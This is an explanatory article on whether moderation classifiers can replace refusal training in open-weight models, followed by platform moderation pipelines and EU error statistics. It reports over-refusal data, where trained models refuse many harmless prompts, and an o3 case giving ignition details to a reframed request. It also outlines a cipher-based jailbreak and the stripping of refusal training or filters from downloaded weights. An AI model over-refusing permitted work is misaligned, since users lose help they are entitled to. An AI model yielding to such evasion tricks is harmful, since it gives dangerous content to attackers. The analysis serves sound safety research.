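# Can Separate Moderation Classifiers Replace Refusal Training in Open-Weight Models?

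## What are the two safeguards, and what would replacing one with the other require?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will often help with harmful requests unless its developer takes steps to prevent it. Developers have two main ways to do this. *Refusal training* adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it declines harmful requests. A *moderation classifier* is a separate program that labels content as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Other software then blocks the disallowed content, and the model's weights stay the same. Large online platforms have long used classifiers, together with human reviewers, to moderate users' posts. A *guard model* is a classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs, and it is usually a language model too.

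Companies that keep their models on their own servers tend to use both methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mixture as training, content classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies. *Open-weight models* are harder to protect because anyone can download their weights and run them outside the developer's control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

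There are practical reasons to replace refusal training with a classifier. Changing what a model refuses requires retraining it, and refusal training tends to make a model refuse harmless questions too. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe external filters as modular and easy to update, but with gaps in coverage. Much also depends on the *operator*, whoever runs the model and decides which checks are switched on.

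### One request, two systems

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example of a refusal. A user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot trace them. The user scrambles the letters of the question with a simple cipher and tells the model to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. A single model, o1, handles the whole request. In its written reasoning, it decodes the question, recalls OpenAI's policy against facilitating wrongdoing, and concludes that the cipher is a trick. It then gives a one-sentence refusal.

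The same message could instead go to a compliant model, one with no refusal training, that has a classifier on either side of it. The input classifier scores the message first. If the score is high enough, the software returns a stock apology without running the model. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the output classifier scores it before the user receives it. Two checks are better than one here because the input classifier may give the cipher's scrambled letters a low score, while plain advice on hiding money from the police is much easier for the output classifier to recognise.

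Some systems merge the two checks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic built a classifier that scores the prompt first, then scores the reply together with the prompt, in batches, as the model produces it. With any output check, though, the compliant model may have produced part or all of the harmful answer by the time the check flags it. Only the operator's software then keeps the answer from the user.

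### How refusal training works

Developers start with a model that can follow instructions but has had no safety training. OpenAI's procedure for o1 begins by training such a model for helpfulness alone. Developers then use three techniques, often in combination.

The simplest way to train refusals is by demonstration. The developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a suitable refusal, mixes the pairs into ordinary training examples and trains the model to imitate them all. This can work with relatively few refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined 20,000 ordinary examples with 1,000 refusals, and two of their three models then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts. OpenAI's version for o1 also gives the model the text of the relevant policy, records its reasoning and answer, and deletes the policy text from the training example so that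 the model learns to recall the policy unprompted.

Preference data consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, and for a harmful prompt the better reply is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that using refusals written by people made the model refuse too much and lose other abilities. Refusals that the model itself had generated, under instruction, did not have these effects.

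In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Traditionally the score depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI moved away from this. Its model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request sounded like an engineering problem, and refused when a blunter request asked for the same details. For GPT-5 the company used a different reward:

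r = h × s

Here h is the helpfulness of the reply and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply scores zero, however helpful, and a curt refusal scores low. On a risky question, the highest-scoring reply is often a partial answer that gives general information and leaves out the dangerous specifics. A filter that can only block or pass replies can't produce such an answer.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these techniques on the same untreated models. It used 420 test prompts based on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and many of the prompts included tricks meant to get past refusals. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of them before training, 34.3% after training on plain demonstrations, 6.7% after demonstrations that included reasoning, and 1.2% after training on preference pairs. The preference run used a different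 set of prompts, so technique alone may not explain its lower rate.

The same training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. On 250 that merely sound dangerous, its refusals rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% respectively. The size of this side effect varies. Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained on demonstrations with reasoning, answered 7.9% of the harmful prompts and refused only 0.8% of the harmless ones.

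Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for this over-refusal. Each training step on a harmful prompt x also shifts the chance of a refusal for every other prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts are in their effect on the model's weights:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

This similarity, K, measured throughout training, was consistently high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. Teaching a model to refuse questions about killing people therefore also makes it more likely to refuse a programmer who asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

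Refusal training does not appear to erase what a model knows. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after this later stage of training and found that they stored factual knowledge in the same places, but that their "refusal direction" differed. This is a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates the prompts it refuses from those it answers. So the model probably still has the untraceable-payments answer but has learned a tendency not to give it. People with access to the weights can attack that tendency directly.

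### From a score to a decision

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of pieces of content that they have labeled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier infers a boundary from the labels without receiving the policy itself, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. The guard model that OpenAI released with that announcement instead takes the written policy along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs a verdict. An operator can therefore edit the policy and use it at once. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

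Neither kind of classifier blocks content by itself. Many classifiers output a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the software blocks the content or sends it for review. A lower threshold stops more harmful content but also more innocent requests.

A common way to set the threshold is to decide first how many false alarms are tolerable. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated theirs to 0.1% on the same collection. Detection figures from the two papers are not directly comparable, because Karne's threshold allows ten times as many false alarms.

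The right threshold also depends on what happens when a score exceeds it. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' designs, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one that uses more. Since a flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, the threshold there can be very low.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier checks them all. The counts here are invented for illustration.

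| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all content that violates the policy, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of violating items that the classifier catches, here 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%.

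The classifier catches most harmful requests and wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes because harmless requests are so much more common. If 10% of requests were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 90%. Precision therefore depends heavily on prevalence, so a figure from a test set with a high proportion of harmful examples is a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

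The same measures apply to refusal training if a refusal counts as a flag. Recall is then the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-positive rate is its rate of over-refusal. However, researchers usually calibrate classifiers on ordinary conversation and measure over-refusal on harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. The same system could easily flag 1% of the former and 30% of the latter, so a fair comparison has to test both safeguards on the same harmless prompts.

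### Who is running the model?

In the simplest situation, *the developer runs the model* and gives users free or paid access to it. The weights stay on the developer's servers and every request passes through the developer's software, so users cannot switch off the safeguards. They can only try to word their requests so that the safeguards fail.

In one situation that downloadable weights create, *another operator runs the model and wants it to be safe*. A company might use an open-weight model for its customer-service page, for example. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that OpenAI trained to refuse. The download includes that training, but OpenAI warns in the card that some operators will need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. The main danger here is accident or neglect. The operator may never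 install a filter, or may weaken the model's refusals by retraining it for an innocent purpose. Tse and colleagues list this weakening among the accident risks of open weights.

In the remaining situation, the person running the model wants the harmful output, so the operator is also the attacker. Casper and colleagues say external filters are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Refusal training can also be removed, with more effort. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of capability among the people who might try, from ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. A skilled team can publish a *stripped model*, an open-weight model whose refusal training somebody has deliberately removed, and unskilled users can then download it.

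### The test of substitution

To replace refusal training, a classifier must stop as much harm while wrongly blocking no more requests. It must also still be running where the harm would occur.

The clause about equal cost is there because either safeguard can stop all harm by blocking everything. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the refusal-trained model still answers, c the share that the compliant model would answer, and R the classifier's recall on the requests in that second share. With both systems blocking the same proportion of the same harmless prompts, the classifier does as well if

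c × (1 − R) ≤ a

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open-weight models on harmful requests in dozens of languages, and on harmless requests with the same sentence patterns. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 4.2% of the translated harmful requests and refused 3.2% of the harmless ones. If a compliant version answered everything, a classifier in front of it would need at least 95.8% recall while flagging no more than 3.2% of the harmless requests to match that performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered only 0.4% of the harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones, so a replacement classifier would need at least 99.6% recall but could flag nearly a third of the harmless requests. That allowance is probably too generous, because safety experts who reviewed a sample of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

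A classifier that replaces refusal training also has a different task from one that supplements it. Karne argues that a classifier adds nothing by catching a request the model already refuses. That is right for a system with both safeguards, but without refusal training, those easy requests become most of what the classifier must catch. A classifier could therefore be a poor supplement but a tolerable replacement, or the reverse, and a single recall figure isn't enough to tell which.

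A developer who runs the model can meet the second condition by leaving the classifier on. If another well-meaning operator runs it, meeting the condition depends on whether they install one. If the person running the model wants the harmful output, they decide whether the classifier runs. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, but they also warn that a few steps of further training can often remove it. When the operator wants harmful output, the fair comparison is therefore between the two safeguards after a determined user has tried to disable them.

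A developer who publishes weights cannot choose which of these situations the model will be used in. A company with a customer-service page and a person who wants to strip out the safeguards can both download the same model, and Tse and colleagues note that an open release has no way to give it to one and withhold it from the other.

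## How do large platforms combine classifiers with human review?

Users cannot switch off a social media platform's classifiers, just as they cannot switch off those of a developer that hosts its own model. But platforms have far more content than any workforce could read. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, of which the company removed less than 1%. Classifiers can handle that volume, but they often misjudge posts whose meaning depends on context. Platforms therefore use software to decide the clearest cases and send some of the others to human reviewers.

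A user might upload a two-minute video about street drugs that shows bags of pills while a voice reads out prices. The footage could come from a dealer's advertisement or from a documentary about addiction.

### From upload to verdict

Platforms can first check whether an uploaded video matches something they have already banned. Software reduces the file to a short code, called a *hash*, and compares it with the codes of known banned files. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead compute the code from the visual pattern of an image, so it stays nearly the same after resizing or a small colour change.

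Some of these lists are shared across the industry. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) names two lists of child sexual abuse images, one from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and one from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. YouTube also keeps hashes of videos it has removed for breaking its own rules, to stop people uploading them again. Matching is quick and needs no new judgement about the content, but it only finds copies, so it misses the drug video, which is new.

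Classifiers then score the video. TikTok runs separate classifiers for images, sound and text, along with software that tracks account behaviour, and has begun to use large language models. An image classifier might recognise the pills while a text classifier picks up slang in the caption. All this happens before the video appears. According to TikTok, more than 96% of the content that its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views at the time.

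The score determines what happens next. In simplified form, the platform sets two thresholds:

- score ≥ *t*<sub>high</sub>: software removes the video
- *t*<sub>low</sub> ≤ score < *t*<sub>high</sub>: a person may review it
- score < *t*<sub>low</sub>: the video goes up

Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the upper part of this design. Software may remove a post when a violation is "near-certain", and it ranks less certain cases for reviewers. TikTok and YouTube describe their thresholds for automatic removal in similar words, without giving numbers. The thresholds can also differ by subject. TikTok gives nudity and youth safety as examples of rules clear-cut enough for automatic removal. The drug video gets a middling score, so it goes into the queue for human review.

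Meta ranks the posts in that queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than by order of arrival. Meta does not give a formula, but multiplying the factors shows the effect. Suppose the drug video has a 60% chance of violating the policy, a severity of 5 and 50,000 expected views. Its priority is 0.6 × 5 × 50,000 = 150,000. A personal insult with a 95% chance of violating the policy, a severity of 1 and 200 expected views gets 190. Reviewers would see the video long before the insult, even though the classifier assigns the insult a much higher chance of violating the policy. If more urgent posts keep arriving, reviewers may never reach the insult.

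User reports enter the same process. YouTube acts on a user's report only after a human reviewer has confirmed the violation. Meta's software resolves some reports without human review, and TikTok's does the same for clear-cut ones. YouTube and TikTok also run separate reporting channels for expert organisations, and YouTube prioritises those organisations' reports.

Meta's *How review teams work* explains that the company sends difficult posts to reviewers who know the language and the subject, and that these reviewers can pass cases up to specialists. TikTok's software marks suspicious objects in individual frames so that moderators can find them quickly. A YouTube reviewer can remove a video, restrict it to adults, or leave it up behind a warning with comments and sharing disabled. YouTube also makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. The drug video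 may therefore stay up if it is a documentary, even though the pills and prices that raised its score would look the same in a dealer's video.

If a reviewer takes a video for an advertisement and removes it, the uploader can appeal. At YouTube, a person handles the appeal and upholds or reverses the decision. TikTok also sends appeals to its moderators.

A removal that stands can count against the account. YouTube gives a warning for a first violation and a "strike" for the next. One strike stops the channel from posting for a week, and a second stops it for two weeks. After three strikes within 90 days, YouTube terminates the channel and removes all its videos. It can also terminate a channel immediately for severe abuse. Meta has used two grades of strike, according to the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Severe strikes carry stricter penalties,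 which can include losing access to live video and advertising.

Reviewers' decisions then become training data. Meta says it trains its technology on every one, and YouTube supplies most of its automated systems with millions of data points from human reviews. The decision on the drug video is particularly useful because the classifier was unsure about that video. The choice of posts to review therefore affects how quickly the classifier improves. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on users' reports, many of them about trivial or plainly harmless posts. The company found that many of those decisions did little to improve its technology.

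### How the companies divide the work

YouTube describes the most cautious arrangement of the three. Its software removes spam and re-uploads automatically, and may act on other content without human review when its confidence is high. In most cases, though, the software only flags a video for a trained reviewer, who evaluates it before YouTube takes any action.

TikTok relies much more on automatic removal. It took down 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that automated systems removed 152.6 million of them, or 87%. In the first quarter of 2026, automated systems removed 178.0 million out of 184.0 million, or 97% (IT-Online, 2026). The remainder, which presumably includes most of the removals that people decided, fell from 22.7 million videos to 6.0 million.

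TikTok still employs thousands of safety staff. They concentrate on misinformation, hate speech and harassment, where decisions often depend on context. They also hear appeals, review videos that become popular and update the detection rules. The number of videos that moderators removed for shocking or graphic content fell by 60% over 2024 as software took on more of this work.

Meta has changed its division of work twice since the start of 2025. Its filters used to scan for every kind of violation. On 7 January 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that they would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) also quotes his promise that the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". In the simplified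 scheme above, Meta raised *t*<sub>high</sub> and stopped searching for some violations altogether, neither of which requires a new classifier.

Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying and harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta had also relaxed its hate speech rules, so the drop in hateful content removals is partly due to the change in what counts as a violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas. That would suggest that many of the removals Meta stopped making were mistakes or involved posts that few people saw, though the prevalence estimate is Meta's own.

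### Language models in the reviewer's place

The second change concerns posts that the older classifiers are unsure about. In December 2025, Meta said it would move to large language models over the next few years and need less human review. In March 2026, it added that it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture is one of the companies that have supplied Meta with moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

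By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* article. Meta planned to have the models handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) also gives the current share as half. However, the 90% in its title refers to staff, while the *Financial Times* figure refers to tasks for certain types of content.

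The pipeline keeps the same structure under this plan, but a second, more capable model now does much of the work that people did in the middle. Anthropic's two-stage chatbot filter has a similar structure. Meta trained its language models partly on decisions human reviewers made in appeals. Meta says people will continue to write the policies, evaluate the models and play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against losing an account and reports to the police.

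Some Meta employees think the company has gone too far with AI moderation. They told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the new systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that users find wrongful removals harder to reverse (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee described "skeleton teams", and *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied that its models make fewer mistakes than people and find more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the employees were describing particular failures and Meta was describing average performance.

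With fewer reviewers, platforms get fewer fresh human labels for training and checking their models. To measure how many of its removals are correct, Meta has had people label samples of past decisions, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would also help measure the prevalence of violating content. If similar models make the decisions and label the samples, the measurement will miss any mistakes they share. Having people label at least part of each sample would guard against this.

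### Why the labels in EU records are unreliable

The European Union's Digital Services Act appears to offer a way to compare platforms. It requires large platforms to file a record in a public database each time they remove or restrict content. Each record states whether software detected the content and whether the decision was automated fully, partly or not at all. The companies also publish summary reports on the same activity. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports with the database for eight platforms, using all 630 million records from July to December 2025.

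| Platform | Label on its database records | Company's own summary report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 91% fully automated | 93.8% handled without human review |
| X | Almost none automated | 20.9 million actions on its own initiative, a category absent from its records |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Very high levels of full automation |

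TikTok's two figures roughly agree; the second comes from Global Dating Insights, a trade news site. X's records are the hardest to believe. They show almost no automation, yet X nearly always acted on the day the user posted the content. People would have had to receive, read and judge nearly all of these posts within hours, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Either the automation label or the date is probably wrong.

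Other parts of X's records are just as odd. Nearly all of them classify the content as synthetic media (artificially generated or altered material), and only a few dozen as text, although X mainly hosts short written posts. The company may be entering fixed values regardless of the case. The delay problem dates back to at least 2024. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, found a delay of zero in every record that X filed between March and October of that year.

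The database's coverage is also incomplete. X files records only for illegal content that somebody has reported, and it filed about 220,000 in the second half of 2025. Its summary report lists about 20.9 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service. Even if the labels were accurate, they would describe only about one in a hundred of X's actions. YouTube has a similar gap for users' content, with about 30 million such actions in its summary report and 170,000 in the database.

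The labels also lack a shared definition. Suppose a reviewer bans the drug video on Monday, and hash matching removes 500 copies of it on Tuesday. One company could reasonably record 500 fully automated decisions, while another could call them partly automated because a person judged the original. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions for that kind of reason, but they note that the data cannot show why a company's two sets of figures disagree, since differences in counting and reporting errors would look the same.

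Nobody outside the companies can easily tell which figure is right, because the companies supply both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the records against the platforms' internal data, which the Act allows regulators and approved researchers to request. Until then, TikTok's 91% is reasonable evidence of heavy automation, since its other figures also suggest it, but X's near-zero figure is poor evidence of human review.

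Even a correct percentage would understate the work people do, because the database contains only decisions to remove or restrict something. If reviewers clear nine flagged videos for every one they take down, the database includes only the removal.

### What the arrangement depends on

Moderating this way requires powers that a company has because it runs the platform. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no such powers over the copies that other people run.

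All content crosses the operator's servers, so the platform can compare every upload with its lists of hashes and score it with a classifier before anyone else sees it. It can also hold a post for review. TikTok's account implies that a video flagged at upload stays unpublished until a moderator clears it. After removing a post, the platform can delete other copies on its own service and block new ones.

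*The operator can suspend accounts.* A classifier that misses most of a spammer's posts may still catch enough of them to get the account suspended, which removes the rest as well. Account activity also provides evidence that no single post contains. Meta describes a case in which someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a human reviewer, but Meta's AI system identified the combination as a hijacking. People who lose an account can try to open another, so platforms also screen new ones. TikTok says its automated systems prevented the creation of more than 2 billion spam accounts in 2024.

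A post stays on the company's servers, so the operator can check it again later, and a mistaken decision to allow it need not be final. TikTok's software may send a video to moderators once it has many views, even if the video passed the first check. In the second half of 2025, the median time between an item's creation on Pinterest and the company's action against it was 372 days. Operators can also reverse mistaken removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that the company restores some posts after finding its own mistakes, without waiting for an appeal.

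*The operator can change the rules quickly.* TikTok's staff add keywords and detection rules as new kinds of harmful content appear. Meta decided in January 2025 to raise its thresholds and stop scanning for minor violations, and it could reverse that decision just as easily. Users cannot keep using an older version of Facebook if the rules become stricter.

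## How often do platform moderation systems make mistakes?

Platforms remove some posts that break no rule and leave up others that do. Meta estimates that roughly one in ten of its removals is a mistake, and its EU figures suggest that Facebook's software catches only about half of the violating content. The companies produce almost all such figures themselves, and the figures do not all measure the same thing.

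### The first standard EU figures

The EU requires large platforms to report how well their automated moderation works, and in July 2025 it introduced a standard template for these reports. The template covers precision, recall and *accuracy*, which is the share of all decisions to remove content or leave it up that were correct. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the first responses, which cover July to December 2025 and rely on each company's measurements of its own systems.

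| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violating share of tested items (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
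| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The companies did not report the last column, but it follows from the other three. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and v the share of tested items that broke the rules. Then

1 − A = v × (1 − R) + v × R × (1 − P) / P

The left side of the equation is the share of decisions that were wrong. On the right, the first term is the share that were missed violations, and the second is the share that were wrongful flags. For TikTok, solving the equation gives v ≈ 0.96, so about 96% of the items in its test must have broken the rules.

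TikTok presumably tested its software on videos it already had some reason to suspect, rather than on ordinary uploads. If so, its recall of 0.938 leaves out violations that nobody suspected. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on posts much closer to ordinary ones, where violations are harder to find. TikTok's higher recall is therefore not evidence that it misses a smaller share of violations than Facebook does.

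Snapchat's reported precision of 0.94, recall of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.84 are inconsistent. On any one set of items, that precision and recall would mean accuracy of at least 0.88, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat must have calculated the three figures from different items or weighted them differently.

YouTube's recall for users' content is even stranger. Taken literally, its figures mean that its software caught about 3 in every 2,000 violating items from users but nearly every violating advertisement. This may be because YouTube counted only what its software removed by itself. The software usually flags a video for a person to judge, so recall counted this way would be very low even if the software found many more violations.

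Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that neither the law nor the template specifies what data companies should use to calculate accuracy. A company could have people re-check a random sample of its decisions, or it could report the share of decisions that nobody overturned on appeal, which takes almost no extra work because the records already exist. The template does require each company to describe its method.

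The companies also broke the figures down differently. The EU wanted separate results for each of its 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24 and X supplied seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

A platform's overall precision can also be high even when its precision on particular subjects is poor. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 19.3 million automated removals of ordinary users' content in the EU in the first half of 2025. More than half were for spam, and less than 4% were for hateful conduct, bullying and incitement to violence combined. If all the removals in those three categories had been wrong and all the others right, Facebook's overall precision would still have been above 96%.

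### How high accuracy hides missed posts

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 500 violate its rules, and uses a classifier with Facebook's reported recall and precision. The classifier catches 0.52 × 500 = 260 violating posts and misses 240. With precision of 0.96, it also wrongly flags 11 harmless posts. That makes 251 mistakes in a million decisions:

accuracy = 1 − 251 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.9997

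If 500 of a platform's one million posts broke its rules, the platform could truthfully report 99.97% accuracy while leaving up nearly half of the violating posts. Software that removed nothing would make only 500 mistakes and score 99.95%.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. More than four in ten of the comments it removed were not toxic.

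In the million-post example, the false-positive rate is about 0.001%, or 11 of 999,500 harmless posts. A rate of 1%, which Karne allowed when testing classifiers on chatbot prompts, would produce about 10,000 wrong flags. Even if the classifier caught all 500 violating posts, its precision would be below 5%. If the platform deleted every flagged post, it would remove about twenty harmless posts for each violating one.

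### How companies estimate what they missed

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because a company can have people check a random sample of the posts it removed. Recall is harder to estimate, because it also depends on the violations the company missed, which are scattered among all the posts it left up.

In the example, the 240 missed posts are hidden among almost a million others, or about one in 4,200. Someone who read 10,000 of the unflagged posts at random would expect to find two or three violations, far too few for a reliable estimate. If p is the share of unflagged posts that break the rules, the sample needed to estimate it to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is roughly

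n ≈ (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

For p = 1/4,200, that is about 400,000 posts. The company would need to repeat the exercise for each language or subject it wanted a separate figure for.

Wei and colleagues suggest a cheaper method. A second classifier sorts the unflagged posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a random sample from each group, labeling more posts from groups where it is least clear whether posts break the rules. The company weights the results by the size of each group. In their simulations, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people still decide which posts break the rules.

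Some platforms already sample content that is still up in order to estimate prevalence. Combined with the number of correct removals, prevalence gives recall:

recall = correct removals / (correct removals + violating posts still up)

Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies make this calculation internally, but outsiders cannot easily do it with Meta's published figures. Meta samples the content that people see, so a popular post is more likely to enter the sample than one that nobody opens. This measures users' exposure to harmful content well, but it doesn't give the number of violating posts.

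Even trends in prevalence are hard to interpret. Meta reports that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It credits the decline to language models that found violations its older systems had missed. But Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in these reports, so part of the decline could come from the change in measurement.

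YouTube's figures can shift for similar reasons. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the share of views going to violating videos to stricter rules on online gambling, which made previously acceptable videos violations. Google also revised its counts of removed comments and reinstated videos for one quarter of 2023 because of bugs in its reporting system.

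### How reliable are human reviewers?

All of these estimates treat a person's judgement as the right answer. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that its human labelers sometimes make mistakes in both directions. It says these mistakes typically don't affect the precision estimate, but doesn't give the labelers' error rate.

A change in how Meta trained its reviewers gives some idea of how much their judgements can vary. The estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, rather than to a change in what users posted. If Meta is right, these changes led reviewers to find about 50% more violations in similar content. If the new labels are more accurate, reviewers had previously missed about a third of the violations in the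 sample.

Some moderation decisions may have no clear right answer. At least ten people labelled each comment that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic. If four out of ten people called a comment toxic, a classifier's decision to flag it counts as an error, but it would have counted as correct if one more person had called the comment toxic.

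Meta bases its claim that its newer AI systems outperform its reviewers on tests described in a company statement, reported by Harrison Dupré. The AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average and found 10% more violations, according to the statement. That is a modest improvement. If reviewers got 100 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, for example, the AI systems would get about 87 wrong. The statement doesn't include either error rate, so both could be low or both could be high.

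Meta's worldwide precision may also reflect human error. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, well below the 96% and 97% that Meta reported for automated moderation in the EU. The worldwide figures include reviewers' decisions, which may explain the gap, though the two sets of figures also cover different periods and regions. If reviewers' decisions do explain it, removals that involve a person are wrong more often than fully automated ones. That would not mean that people are worse at the job, because Meta sends them the posts that are difficult for software to classify.

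### When one fault affects many users

A software fault can affect every post the software checks, while a careless reviewer can affect only the posts in their own queue. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called "a very brief period of the quarter". The company did not give the number of posts or the exact dates.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the previous quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. If the normal rate was similar when the bug struck, the bug would have caused more than half a million extra wrongful removals each day it lasted, but Meta's quarterly error rate would still have changed little.

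Wrongful bans do more damage, because the user loses the whole account. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Facebook and Instagram users who lost their accounts by mistake in 2026 and often found that another AI system handled their appeals. If the second system has the same fault that caused the ban, it may repeat the mistake.

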